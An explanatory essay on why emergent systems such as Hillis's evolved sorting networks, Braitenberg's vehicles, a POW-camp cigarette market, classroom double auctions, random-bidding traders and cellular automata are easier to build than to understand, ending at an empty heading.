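# Why market economies and other emergent systems are easier to create than to understand

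## Making something without understanding it

In a market economy, prices and quantities result from the separate decisions of many buyers and sellers, without a central plan. Setting one up can take little more than a few rules about who owns what and how people may trade. Predicting what the market will do, or explaining in detail what it did, is much harder, even for economists who know the rules perfectly. Other systems made of many interacting parts, such as simulated evolution, turbulent fluids and trained neural networks, are also easier to create than to understand. This has more than one cause, and a cause that matters a lot for markets may matter little in other systems.

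In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), the computer scientist Danny Hillis described a simulation of evolution he had written. After tens of thousands of generations, it produced very efficient programs for sorting numbers. He admitted that he did not "understand in detail how they were produced or how they work". He added that if the simulation had failed, he would have had "very little idea about how to fix it".

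### How the sorting programs evolved

A program of this kind, called a sorting network, is a fixed list of instructions. Each instruction compares the numbers at two positions, or lines, and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. An example in *How Composite Novelty Overcomes Deception and Discovers Minimal Sorting Networks* has four lines and needs five comparisons. One way is to compare lines 1 and 2, then lines 3 and 4, which puts each pair in order. Comparing lines 1 and 3 then brings the smallest number to line 1, and comparing lines 2 and 4 brings the largest to line 4. The last comparison, of lines 2 and 3, puts the middle two numbers in order. A reader who follows these steps can see what each comparison is for. Without the last one, the smallest and largest numbers would still end up in the right places, but the middle two would sometimes be reversed.

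For sixteen lines, however, experts have repeatedly guessed wrong about how few comparisons are needed. In 1962 R. C. Bose and R. J. Nelson published a method that needed 65, and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others reduced the number to 63 in 1964, and to 62 and then 60 in 1969. Hillis (1990) recounts this history in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, then describes his own method in full, for a somewhat smaller run than the one he had described two years earlier.

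The simulation held 65,536 individuals on a grid. Each carried two sets of number strings, modelled on paired chromosomes, and each set coded for 60 comparisons. Where the two sets agreed at a position, the individual's network got one comparison; where they differed, it got both, so a network had between 60 and 120. Hillis copied the first 32 comparisons from the best networks then known and filled in the rest at random. The computer tried every network on a random sample of inputs, scored it by the share it sorted correctly, and threw away the worse half of the population. Survivors mated with near neighbours. Each parent passed on strings spliced from its own two sets, with a random change at about one site in a thousand, and the offspring took the parents' place on the grid. This cycle repeated for up to 5,000 generations.

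No one stated how a good network works at any point in the cycle. The best network used 65 comparisons, the same number as the 1962 method. Checking a network is easy, because one that correctly sorts every arrangement of zeros and ones will sort anything, and sixteen lines have only 65,536 such arrangements. Hillis could therefore be certain that a network worked without having an explanation of why.

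By 1990 Hillis knew how to fix the simulation. He had looked closely at his runs and found that populations settled on a few decent networks that could improve only by first getting worse, and that most of the test inputs had become so easy that they no longer distinguished good networks from bad. He added a second population, of "parasites", each a set of 10 to 20 test inputs. A parasite scored a point for every input that the network at its place on the grid failed to sort, so once many networks shared a weakness, test inputs that exposed it multiplied. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the best that a person had found. This only partly qualifies his 1988 admission, because he had come to understand the search but printed a diagram of the 61-comparison network without explaining its arrangement.

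### Rules, emergence and spontaneous order

Some vocabulary is needed before going further. *Interaction rules* are the rules by which each part of a system responds to the parts around it. A *decentralised system* is one whose parts follow such rules without any part directing the whole. *Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of the whole that arises from the parts' interactions and that no part has or aims at. Hillis uses the snowflake as his example. The forces between water molecules produce its sixfold patterns, and the same forces produce whirlpools and make water boil, yet someone who knew only the forces would not easily guess any of the three. (Philosophers dispute whether "emergence" should mean something stronger than this.)

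When an emergent system is made up of people, it is usually called a *spontaneous order*, an orderly pattern that their actions produce without anyone having designed it. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave the classic statement of the idea in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), where he wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Ferguson was thinking more of governments and laws than of markets. He argued that the first man to claim a field and promise it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. The economist F. A. Hayek shortened the phrase to the form most people now quote, "the results of human action but not of human design", according to *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order*.

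Money is a good economic example. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (Barry, 1982) retells the Austrian economist Carl Menger's account of how it arose. Under barter, some goods are easier to trade than others. People whose goods are hard to trade accept the easier ones, even when they have no use for them, because they can exchange them later for what they want. A few alert traders start doing this and others copy them, until one good serves everybody as money, though nobody set out to create a public institution. Menger judged a law by its usefulness, whatever its origin, and noted that legislation had often improved on custom. He did not conclude that unplanned institutions are better than planned ones.

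### Four grades of understanding

"Understanding" a system's behaviour can mean at least four things. The most modest is *knowing the rules* that the parts follow. The next is *reproducing* the behaviour by running those rules and watching the phenomenon appear. Here, *predicting* it means finding out what the system will do with less work than running it would take. *Explaining* it means knowing why the system behaves as it does, well enough to say in advance what an intervention, such as adding a rule or removing a part, would change.

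These do not always come in the same order. Hillis knew the rules of his simulation and could reproduce its results. He could also predict the output of any correct network, which is the same numbers in order, without tracing a single comparison. But he lacked the kind of explanation available for the four-line network above. Evolutionary biologists, by contrast, can often explain what they could not have predicted. Hillis observes that they can explain by natural selection why flying animals have light bones, but not why some animals evolved flight and others did not, and that except in the simplest cases they cannot give the rate or even the direction of change.

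It is also possible to explain one feature of a system without understanding the rest. Simulated populations under steady selection sometimes change very little for a long time and then shift abruptly. In a March draft of *Punctuated Equilibrium Due to Epistasis in Simulated Populations*, Hillis (1988) derived such jumps mathematically from how genes alter one another's effects, and the calculated jumps were consistent with those in his simulations. He could therefore explain one general pattern in how simulated populations evolve, in the same year that he admitted he did not understand his sorting programs.

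Someone who can't explain a system can still learn what an intervention does by making the change and running the system again. This takes almost no effort for a sorting network. Nobody can rerun a national economy with one law altered, so the lack of an explanation is a much bigger problem there.

### Knowing by making, and guessing from outside

Philosophers in one old tradition would have found Hillis's position very odd. The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico argued in 1710, against Descartes, that the true and the made are interchangeable, meaning that people know a thing to the extent that they have made it. *Introduction to Giambattista Vico's New Science* gives his version as "We demonstrate geometry because we make it." According to Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, Vico thought that people could control and predict natural phenomena but never fully understand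 them, because only God had made them. In *The New Science*, Vico applied the principle to society. He held that humanity understands itself best through its own creations, such as language and law, according to EBSCO's summary, *The New Science by Giambattista Vico*.

Esposito traces the same tradition forward to the physicist Richard Feynman, whose blackboard at his death bore a line saying, in effect, that he could not understand what he could not build. Hillis's networks don't contradict Feynman, who claimed only that building is necessary for understanding. They do count against Vico's view that making something is enough to understand it. A follower of Vico might reply that Hillis made the simulation, which he understood, but did not really make the networks in the way a geometer makes things, by laying down every definition and taking every step himself. I think this reply works, but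 if Ferguson was right, nobody made law or money in that way either, so Vico's principle gives no special access to the institutions he wanted it for.

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg describes a series of small imaginary machines and draws from them a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's page about simulating the machines, it is much harder to guess internal structure from behaviour than to create a structure that produces that behaviour.

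Two of the machines, whose wiring appears in teaching notes from the University of Sussex, show why. Vehicle 2b is a cart with a light sensor at each front corner and a motor for each back wheel. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that motor run faster. The builder can quickly work out that the cart will turn towards a lamp ahead and to its left, because the left sensor receives more light and speeds up the right wheel.

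Someone who sees only a cart turning towards a lamp has a harder job than its builder, because uncrossed wires can produce the same turn as crossed ones. In Vehicle 3a, each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, and more light slows that motor. When the lamp is on the left, the left wheel slows, so this cart also turns left. An onlooker could still tell the two apart by their speed, since 2b accelerates into the lamp while 3a slows and comes to rest facing it. But suppose the builder of 2b adds two more wires from each sensor to the motor on its own side, one that speeds the motor up and one that slows it down by exactly as much. Their effects cancel, so watching the cart cannot reveal them. Braitenberg argues, in a passage reprinted in Swarthmore's *Lab 4* (2007), that nobody can determine the mechanism for certain "without opening the box", because there are always many mechanisms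 that would produce the same behaviour. He gives a further reason in a passage on the quotation site Quotewise, where he says that an inventor follows a straight path from a design to its consequences, while someone analysing a machine has to search for the path.

Braitenberg also held that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. He joked that onlookers would call vehicle 2b aggressive, as if it wanted to destroy the lamp. Thought experiments cannot establish this claim about human psychology, although Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Braitenberg's book, points out that engineers had built some very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s. In the Swarthmore exercise, students test the claim by showing light-seeking robots to three people and noting whether those people talk about what the robots like or want. Analysis can be slow even when the wiring is visible. UC Merced's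 *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024) describes a book about the vehicles, by Jeff Yoshimi and Scott Hotton, that took ten years to produce.

Looking inside Vehicle 2b would immediately explain its behaviour, but seeing the complete list of comparisons did not help Hillis. Even the inventor of a mechanism cannot always predict what it will do. In Vehicle 4a, more light speeds up a motor to a certain point but slows it down beyond that. The cart may head for a lamp, veer off when the light grows too strong, circle back and veer off again. Braitenberg warned that readers would struggle to imagine the variety of its behaviour, and according to the University of Sussex notes, one has to run such vehicles to find out what they do. Their builder knows the rules and can reproduce the behaviour, but has no evident shortcut for predicting it.

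### How much a builder needs to know

Builders still need some understanding of what they are making. Hillis, writing about thinking machines, thought a builder would probably need to understand at least some of the principles involved. He rejected the hope that a large enough network of artificial neurons, connected at random, would start to think on its own. He saw the appeal of this idea, since it would spare everyone the work of understanding intelligence first, but he objected that calling intelligence emergent gives a builder no guidance on how to construct it and no insight into why it would work.

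Hillis's example of how far a few principles can go is the simulation of fluids. Physicists have equations for fluid flow but can solve them only in a few simple cases, and calculating the forces among billions of real molecules would be extremely difficult. A cruder method is to fill a hexagonal lattice with identical particles that all move at the same speed and bounce off one another like billiard balls. Real molecules do not follow these rules, but the simulated fluid still shows smooth flow, streams of vortices and even turbulence, which Hillis described as indistinguishable from the real thing. According to him, it is enough that the collisions preserve energy and the number of particles, as real collisions do.

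The physicists who chose the rules already knew a lot about fluids, as Hillis stresses, and they used that knowledge to decide which features to keep and which they could drop. His own simulation also drew on existing knowledge, through the 32 comparisons he copied from earlier networks. Later work on sorting relied on such knowledge even more. *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks* describes a method that first uses the problem's symmetry to break it into easier subgoals, and then uses an evolutionary search to shorten the networks. The results improved on those of half a century of patents and papers.

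## How little it takes to create a market

People can start a market without trying to, and while knowing far less about markets than those physicists knew about fluids. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes how Allied prisoners in Italy and Germany, including Radford himself, did this during the Second World War.

### Cigarettes as money

The camps where Radford was imprisoned usually held 1,200 to 2,500 men. Their captors supplied basic rations, and the Red Cross sent cigarettes and parcels of tinned milk, jam, butter, chocolate and other food. Everyone got roughly the same goods but had different tastes, so a non-smoker might give a friend his cigarettes in return for a chocolate ration. Radford's group reached a transit camp about a fortnight after capture, and its first share of the parcels came a week later. Within another week or two the prisoners had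 rough exchange rates for the various foods. By the end of a month they were quoting all prices in cigarettes.

At first these prices differed from one building to the next. According to a story that went round the camp, a padre set out with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes, traded from building to building, and returned to his bed with a complete food parcel as well as the cheese and cigarettes. In the permanent camps the prisoners put up notice boards where anyone could advertise what he wanted and offered, and prices drew closer together. Prices also came to depend on the day of the week. Fresh bread arrived on Mondays and Thursdays, so a ration that cost seven cigarettes could fetch eight by the night before a delivery, and one man always kept a ration back to sell then.

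This looks like Menger's account of the origin of money, since even non-smokers took cigarettes to spend later. Berg (2013), in *Was "Cigarette-Money" in World War II POW Camps a Case of Commodity Money Origination?*, finds significant problems with treating the cigarettes as an example of money's origin. One difficulty is that the prisoners had all used money before the war, so nobody had to discover the idea. Radford insisted that the camp's economy was a response to immediate needs and not a conscious imitation of the world outside, but one participant's impression cannot settle that. The camp better supports the narrower claim that people who already know what trading is can create a working market in weeks without anyone planning it.

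This market was harder to understand than to create. In August 1944 the supplies of food parcels and cigarettes both halved. Food prices fell a little, because smokers were less willing to cut down on cigarettes than on food, which left fewer cigarettes to spend. The prisoners had expected prices to stay the same, since the supply of cigarettes, which they used as money, had fallen as much as the supply of food. Relative prices changed more, with bread rising and chocolate and sugar falling. German margarine and jam, which nobody had wanted while there was plenty of Canadian butter and marmalade, became worth something.

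These shifts ruined two attempts to manage the camp's economy. Around D-Day, the camp's restaurant and its officer-run shop had introduced a paper currency, the Bully Mark, fully backed by food. The shop also set recommended prices and could cross out any advertisement more than 5 per cent away from them. Both schemes worked while food was plentiful. After August the shop filled with dried fruit, chocolate and sugar that the restaurant could not buy, and the Bully Mark fell from one cigarette to four-fifths of one, then further. The officers raised and lowered the recommended prices overall but rarely changed them relative to one another, so more and more sellers turned to the black market, and eventually the officers gave up. Radford could explain all of this afterwards, but the people who ran the schemes had not predicted it.

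### Prices in a classroom

Radford could not check whether the camp's prices were those economic theory would predict, because he did not know how much each prisoner wanted each good. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), the economist Vernon Smith avoided this problem by setting how much each trader valued the good. He split a class at random into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good and gave each student a card with a number that nobody else could see. A buyer's number was the most he could pay for one unit, and a seller's was the least he could accept. Smith told them to think of the gap between their number and the price as their profit.

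The students traded in a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. A buyer might raise his hand and offer a dollar, a seller might ask for $3.60, and anyone could accept an offer from the other side at any moment. Accepting made the deal binding, and the pair dropped out until the next trading period, when everyone started again with the same cards. Each period lasted five to ten minutes.

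The first experiment had eleven buyers, whose cards ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers with the same range. At a price of $2.00, six buyers would be willing to buy and six sellers to sell. A price at which the amount demanded equals the amount supplied is an *equilibrium*. (For a whole economy, an equilibrium is a set of prices that does this for every good at once.) At $2.50, there would be eight willing sellers but only four willing buyers, so *excess demand*, the amount demanded minus the amount supplied, would be minus four.

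The average price rose from $1.80 in the first period to $1.86 in the second and $2.02 in the third, then was $2.03 in the last two, close to the equilibrium of $2.00. The students made between five and seven deals in each period. Smith pointed out that every buyer could instead have dealt with the seller who held the same number, which would have meant eleven deals and no profit for anyone. None of the students could have worked out the equilibrium, because they knew only their own cards and the offers and deals they had heard. Smith's markets had a few dozen traders at most, although economists usually supposed that this kind of competition needed an indefinitely large number.

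Most of his other markets converged too. In one, the average price rose from $5.29 to $10.90 in four periods, close to the predicted $10.75. In one exception, every seller's card read $3.10, which made $3.10 the equilibrium, but the price stayed about 20 cents too high. Smith later tried the same cards with real money, including five cents just for making a deal, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10.

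In another experiment only the sellers could call out prices, as in a shop. Smith expected this to keep prices high. In the first period five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, but they saw others buy for as little as $2.00. They then refused high offers, and average prices stayed below the predicted $2.25 until Smith let buyers make offers again. He had written all the rules and knew the number on every card, but he still expected the wrong result. He cautioned that one experiment was not enough to confirm the finding.

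Smith also tried to find out why prices converged. His data fitted an explanation based on unattainable profits better than the standard one, from the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, that prices move in response to excess demand. If everyone willing to trade at a given price could do so, their profits in the first experiment would total $7.50 at the equilibrium price but $8.50 at $2.50. Traders may hope for a share of the extra dollar, but they cannot all get it, and Smith suggested that sellers lower their prices to avoid ending up with nothing. He expected that further experiments might force him to revise this account.

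### Traders that bid at random

Smith's students were trying to make a profit. In 1993 Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment suggesting that even this might be unnecessary. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the experiment began in a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Twelve traders, mostly business students, used computers to trade in a double auction, and prices soon settled close to the predicted range of $82 to $86. The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and prices reached the same range but fluctuated more.

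Gode and Sunder's students wanted to compete against a program written by their teachers, so the two wrote one with a single line of code. When selling, it picked a random price between the unit's cost and $200. When buying, it bid a random price between zero and the unit's value. It had no memory, and no code for learning or maximising profit. Its only restriction was that it could not propose a deal at a loss.

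Twelve copies of this program produced more erratic prices than the students had, but the prices still came close to the equilibrium. More surprisingly, the market's *efficiency* was around 99 per cent, practically the same as for the students. Efficiency is the traders' total profit as a share of the most they could have made. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the high efficiency. They also tried random traders without the no-loss rule. Across the five markets in the 1993 paper, efficiency averaged about 78 per cent without the rule, 99 per cent with it and 98 per cent for people.

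An example shows roughly why this works. Suppose one buyer values a unit at $150 and another at $90, and both bid at random up to those values. The $150 buyer will bid more than $90 two-fifths of the time, which the other can never do, so she is more likely to get the unit. Low-cost sellers have a similar advantage, and no trader can lose money on a deal. Gode and Sunder also analysed a simple case mathematically, with one buyer and one seller who ought to trade and any number of others who might prevent that trade. Expected efficiency never fell below about 80 per cent. They concluded that the high efficiency of double auctions comes largely from the rules of exchange rather than the traders' motives or intelligence.

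Random trading can account for some features of a real exchange. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, modelled the London Stock Exchange as if orders arrived at random. Their model explained 96 per cent of the variation across stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

Random traders do less well on prices. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), showed that the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that one can predict the size of the error from the probabilities alone. In Smith's market with identical sellers, for example, random sellers with a cost of $3.10 would ask for prices scattered above $3.10 and never below it, so the average would be too high. Because these traders learn nothing, it would be just as high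 in the tenth period as in the first. Smith's paid students reached $3.10 in three periods. Cliff and Bruten then built traders with a simple learning rule, and Cliff (2008) reports that these succeeded in markets where the random ones had failed.

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat deny that prices converge at all when traders bid at random. The typical standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 in their simulations, against 1.70 in experiments with people. Prices may draw together during a period, but they scatter again when the next one begins. Gjerstad and Shachat also object to Gode and Sunder's description of the no-loss rule as a budget that the market imposes. A market can stop a buyer from spending money she does not have, but not from paying more than a good is worth to her, because only she knows that value. Traders themselves must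 therefore refuse to trade at a loss, and Gode and Sunder's own results show that efficiency suffers when they do not.

This objection is convincing, but it only narrows the 1993 result. Sunder now calls the no-loss rule a very weak form of individual rationality, which is close to his critics' view. Traders who only avoid losses can capture nearly all the available gains in a double auction, though they need to learn something before prices will settle. The result also weakens when goods pass through several markets. According to *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, random traders in a series of connected markets did significantly worse than people usually do in comparable experiments. A national economy has a vast number of connected markets, and some of them may not settle even when the traders are intelligent.

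### What the camp and the classroom took for granted

In all these cases, someone other than the traders had already solved problems that trading alone cannot easily solve. Smith's students could not steal one another's cards, deliver faulty goods or refuse to pay, and neither could Sunder's programs. In Radford's camp, the Red Cross decided who owned what at the start of each week, and nobody had to trade to eat. The senior British officer backed the shop, which started with capital borrowed from the Red Cross cigarette store.

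The prisoners also lived at close quarters, which must have made it harder to get away with cheating. One trader, Sam, paid for sugar rations several days before he received them, with only an entry in a book as security. When a fall in the price of treacle and an unexpected delivery of parcels ruined him, he still paid everyone in full. But several standing contracts to exchange bread for cigarettes were broken after August 1944, when bread became more valuable.

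Production makes such problems much worse. Someone who builds a factory has to believe that nobody will seize it, that suppliers will deliver and that customers will pay, perhaps years later. This takes secure property, courts or some other means of enforcing contracts, and a good deal of trust between strangers. The camp had almost no production, and Smith's students never waited more than a few minutes for anything.

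The collapse of communism in Europe and the Soviet Union tested how much these institutions matter. Governments across the region freed prices and allowed private trade in the early 1990s, and people began buying and selling almost at once. But output fell much further in some countries than in others. *Transition* (2002), a World Bank review of the first decade, compared central and south-eastern Europe and the Baltic states with the Commonwealth of Independent States, made up of the other former Soviet republics. In the European and Baltic countries, output fell for nearly four years on average, by a little over a fifth, and by 2000 it was slightly above its 1990 level. In the Commonwealth, it fell for more than six years, by about half, and in 2000 it was still less than two-thirds of its 1990 level.

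Differences in institutions are only part of the explanation. Several countries in the Commonwealth had wars, most were further from western European customers, and all had lived under central planning for longer than Poland or Hungary. Latvia, in the more successful group, still lost about half its output before it recovered. Official figures probably exaggerate the collapse, since they included Soviet goods that nobody wanted and missed much of the new private trade. Still, the comparison shows that freeing prices is not enough to produce a flourishing market economy within a few years.

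Russia freed most of its prices in January 1992, and street traders soon filled Moscow's pavements. But by 1998, Russian industrial firms were settling about half of their sales by barter. Economists disagree about how much of this was due to a shortage of money, tax avoidance or the difficulty of collecting debts. Unlike these firms, Radford's prisoners had no factories to keep running, but they had also gone back to barter when cigarettes ran short.

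Trade is easy to start among people who hold their goods securely and can expect others to keep their side of a bargain. Where those conditions are missing, creating them can take decades, and economists know much less about how to do that than about how to run a double auction. But even where the institutions are good, deciding the outcomes one by one is far harder than letting people trade. An official would have needed to see all 22 cards to arrange the best set of deals in Smith's first experiment, whereas each student needed only his own card and the prices he heard, which carried some information about the other cards. The officers who fixed prices in Radford's camp could not keep up with a few dozen goods and a couple of thousand men. Economists now design some markets, but they choose the rules and leave the trades to the people taking part.

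## Emergence and the limits of knowing the rules

The prices in Smith's classroom were emergent because they arose from the students' offers without any student aiming at them. People disagree about whether calling them emergent is useful. In *The Futility of Emergence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that it usually isn't. If "emergent" means that large-scale behaviour arises from the interaction of many smaller parts, he wrote, then the word applies to everything above the level of a quark. Calling a market crash emergent would then only distinguish it from a quark, without explaining why it happened.

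### What the word rules out

Yudkowsky thought that learning that something is emergent does not let a person predict anything new about it. He suggested deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence loses any information. He did not object to "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, such as a physicist's account of how chemistry arises from interactions between atoms.

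Suppose many investors have bought shares with borrowed money, and their lenders will sell the shares if the price drops by a tenth. A modest fall can then become a crash, because it sets off some of these sales, which push the price down further and set off more. From this account, we can predict that crashes will be worse where people have borrowed more, and that limits on borrowing will make them milder. We could not predict either from knowing only that crashes are emergent.

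Still, calling a market crash "emergent" does rule out a planner. It means that the crash came from the separate decisions of thousands of traders, although people who lose money often suspect that somebody planned it. This claim could turn out to be false, because investigators might discover a group of traders who had agreed to drive the price down.

Calling something emergent can also narrow the search for an explanation. DragonGod, in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, compares "emergent" to "recursive", which programmers use for a method that applies itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Someone who learns that a sorting method is recursive still can't write it, but can rule out every method that isn't recursive. Similarly, an economist who believes that crashes are emergent will study how traders affect one another, and won't expect to find the properties of a crash in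 any single trader.

DragonGod defines an emergent property as one that none of the parts has to any degree. One commenter objected that weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of the brain under this kind of definition. Another quoted Yudkowsky's 2009 complaint that everyone who defends the word gives it a different meaning.

*Emergence Spirals*, a reply written 18 years after the essay, accuses Yudkowsky of attacking a straw man. A reader then searched the web for "the power of emergence" and found, on the first page of results, respectable works that credited emergence itself with powers. Another reader answered that such a search will always turn up bad arguments, and that Yudkowsky should have taken on the best ones. But Yudkowsky was complaining about how people commonly use the word, so ordinary examples are the right evidence. His complaint does not apply to people who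 use "emergent" to describe the explanation they are still looking for.

### Weak and strong emergence

Ten years before Yudkowsky's essay, the philosopher Mark Bedau gave "emergence" a narrower meaning in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system of small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale property of the system is *weakly emergent* if someone could derive it from the rule, the starting state of the parts, and any outside influences on them, but only by simulation. This means applying the rule step by step to see whether the property appears.

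His example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. The glider, a pattern of five living cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, having moved one cell diagonally. After four million steps it will have moved a million cells, provided nothing gets in its way. The glider's position is not weakly emergent, because anyone can calculate it without simulating every step.

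The R pentomino also starts with five living cells, but it spreads irregularly, leaving debris and throwing off gliders. Bedau asks whether it will grow forever. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

A single system can have some properties that can be derived from its rules and others that can be found only by running it. Gode and Sunder knew every rule of their market of random traders, but they had to run the program to get the list of deals. In a simple case, however, they worked out the market's expected efficiency mathematically.

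*Strong emergence* is a much bolder idea. Bedau takes his definition from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, for whom an emergent property of a whole affects the parts directly, in a way that cannot be reduced to the parts' effects on one another. A strongly emergent crash would influence traders beyond the effects of the prices they saw, the news they heard and the calls they got from their lenders. The account of forced selling above does not require any such influence. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and points out that philosophers who defended its scientific usefulness kept citing the same few papers, by then about 25 years old.

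Some philosophers object that weak emergence is only a fact about what people can work out. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes this objection to Wilson (2013) and tries to answer it. Bedau holds that weak emergence does not depend on what anyone knows. If a property can be derived only by simulation, then even a being who could calculate at unlimited speed would have to simulate. His definition is clear about this but very hard to apply, because showing that a property is weakly emergent requires proving that no shortcut exists. For the R pentomino, Bedau could report only that nobody had found one.

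### Reducing a system and rebuilding it

Scientists can believe that the laws governing the parts fully determine the whole and still be unable to work out how the whole behaves from those laws. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that being able to reduce everything to those laws implies being able to start from them and reconstruct the universe. He called the belief in that implication the "constructionist" hypothesis, and said that it breaks down under "the twin difficulties of scale and complexity". The philosopher Morrison contrasts Anderson's position with that of the physicist Steven Weinberg, who in her account assumes that relatively few laws will give all the information needed about both the parts and the systems they form.

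A physicist who knows the forces between water molecules but has never seen ice must discover that ice is worth looking for, as well as derive it from those forces. Radford did not have to make that kind of discovery when he explained the fall of the Bully Mark, because he already knew that it had fallen.

Anderson's point is compatible with Braitenberg's claim that analysis is harder than invention, because they are describing different tasks. Braitenberg's onlooker sees the behaviour and has to guess the mechanism, whereas Anderson's physicist knows the laws and has to derive the behaviour. Someone building a vehicle does not have to do either, because they can switch it on. Economists often face both problems at once, because they do not know exactly how people make decisions, and even if they did, they could not easily derive the behaviour of a whole economy.

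### Two rules worked by hand

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a more exact reason why knowing the rules may not be enough, which is that some processes are *computationally irreducible*. Nobody can find the outcome of such a process with substantially less work than it takes to run it. His main examples are *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of black or white cells that all change at once. A cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives one outcome for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

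Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If the left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black when either the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only when both the others were white. Starting from one black cell, which counts as row 0, the two rules give these patterns:

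```
row    Rule 90        Rule 30
 0     .....#.....    .....#.....
 1     ....#.#....    ....###....
 2     ...#...#...    ...##..#...
 3     ..#.#.#.#..    ..##.####..
 4     .#.......#.    .##..#...#.
 5     #.#.....#.#    ##.####.###
```

In row 1 of Rule 90, the two cells beside the starting cell turn black because each had one black neighbour, and the starting cell turns white because it had none. In row 2 the middle cell has two black neighbours, so it stays white. In row 4 only the two end cells are black.

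A formula gives the color of any cell in this pattern directly. Let *t* be the row number and *x* the cell's distance to the right of the middle, with negative numbers for the left. The cell is black exactly when *t* + *x* is even and the binomial coefficient "*t* choose (*t* + *x*)/2" is odd. Binomial coefficients are the numbers in Pascal's triangle, where each entry is the sum of the two above it. The sum is odd when exactly one of those two is odd, which is Rule 90 with "odd" in place of "black". Row 4 of Pascal's triangle, for example, is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so only the two end cells in row 4 of the pattern are black.

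You can tell whether the binomial coefficient "*t* choose *k*" is odd without calculating it. If *t* and *k* are each written as a sum of distinct powers of two, the coefficient is odd exactly when every power in the sum for *k* is also in the sum for *t*. In row 1,000, the cell 40 places to the right has *k* = 520. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, and 520 is 512 + 8, the cell is black. The cell 42 places to the right has *k* = 521, or 512 + 8 + 1. The sum for 1,000 has no 1, so that cell is white. This takes a minute on paper, whereas filling in all the rows would require calculating about a million cells.

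The middle column is even easier to predict, and the pattern's symmetry also explains it. The middle cell's neighbours always match, so the cell stays white in every row after the first.

Rule 30's middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding the colour of a cell far down it. Other parts of the pattern are easy to predict. From row 2 onwards, every row begins black, black, white, and the fourth cell is white in even rows and black in odd ones. Applying the rule to the left-hand edge proves this. We can therefore tell that row 1,000,000 begins black, black, white, white without knowing the colour of its middle cell.

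The difficulty can also depend on the starting row. According to *Rule 158*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, seven other rules produce the same triangle as Rule 90 from a single black cell. Rule 146 is one of them. It differs from Rule 90 only when black cells are side by side, which never happens in this triangle. From a more mixed starting row, Rule 146 looks random.

### Proof and conjecture

Failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists. The best-known proof in this area concerns Rule 110, under which a cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour was black, unless it and both its neighbours were all black. According to Coleman's student project on elementary automata, Matthew Cook published a proof around the turn of the century that Rule 110 is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can.

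Some questions about Rule 110 are therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no single method can answer them for every starting row. One is whether a given pattern will ever appear. A method that could always answer this question could also determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

Universality does not make every question about Rule 110 hard. For example, a row that starts all white stays white forever. Universality alone also doesn't show how much work it takes to find the color of a particular cell in row 1,000,000, though that question certainly has an answer.

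Wolfram's wider claims are conjectures. He sorted automata by appearance into four classes: those that settle into a fixed state, those that repeat or form nested patterns, those that look random, and those that produce small structures that move about and collide. From numerical experiments, he hypothesised that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. He also proposed that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why physicists find complex systems so hard to understand. Coleman quotes his even broader principle that "almost all processes that are not obviously simple" perform computations of equivalent sophistication.

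The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld examined these claims in two papers. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they wrote that rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew to have been proved irreducible. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they noted that the definition of irreducibility is rather loose. It is not always clear how to compare the work that different kinds of computer do, and Wolfram allows that irreducible systems may have some "superficial" shortcuts without saying when a shortcut stops being superficial. For lack of anything better, Israeli and Goldenfeld used "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably. No one has proved that a real economy is irreducible, and no one can write down all of its rules.

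### Predicting less than everything

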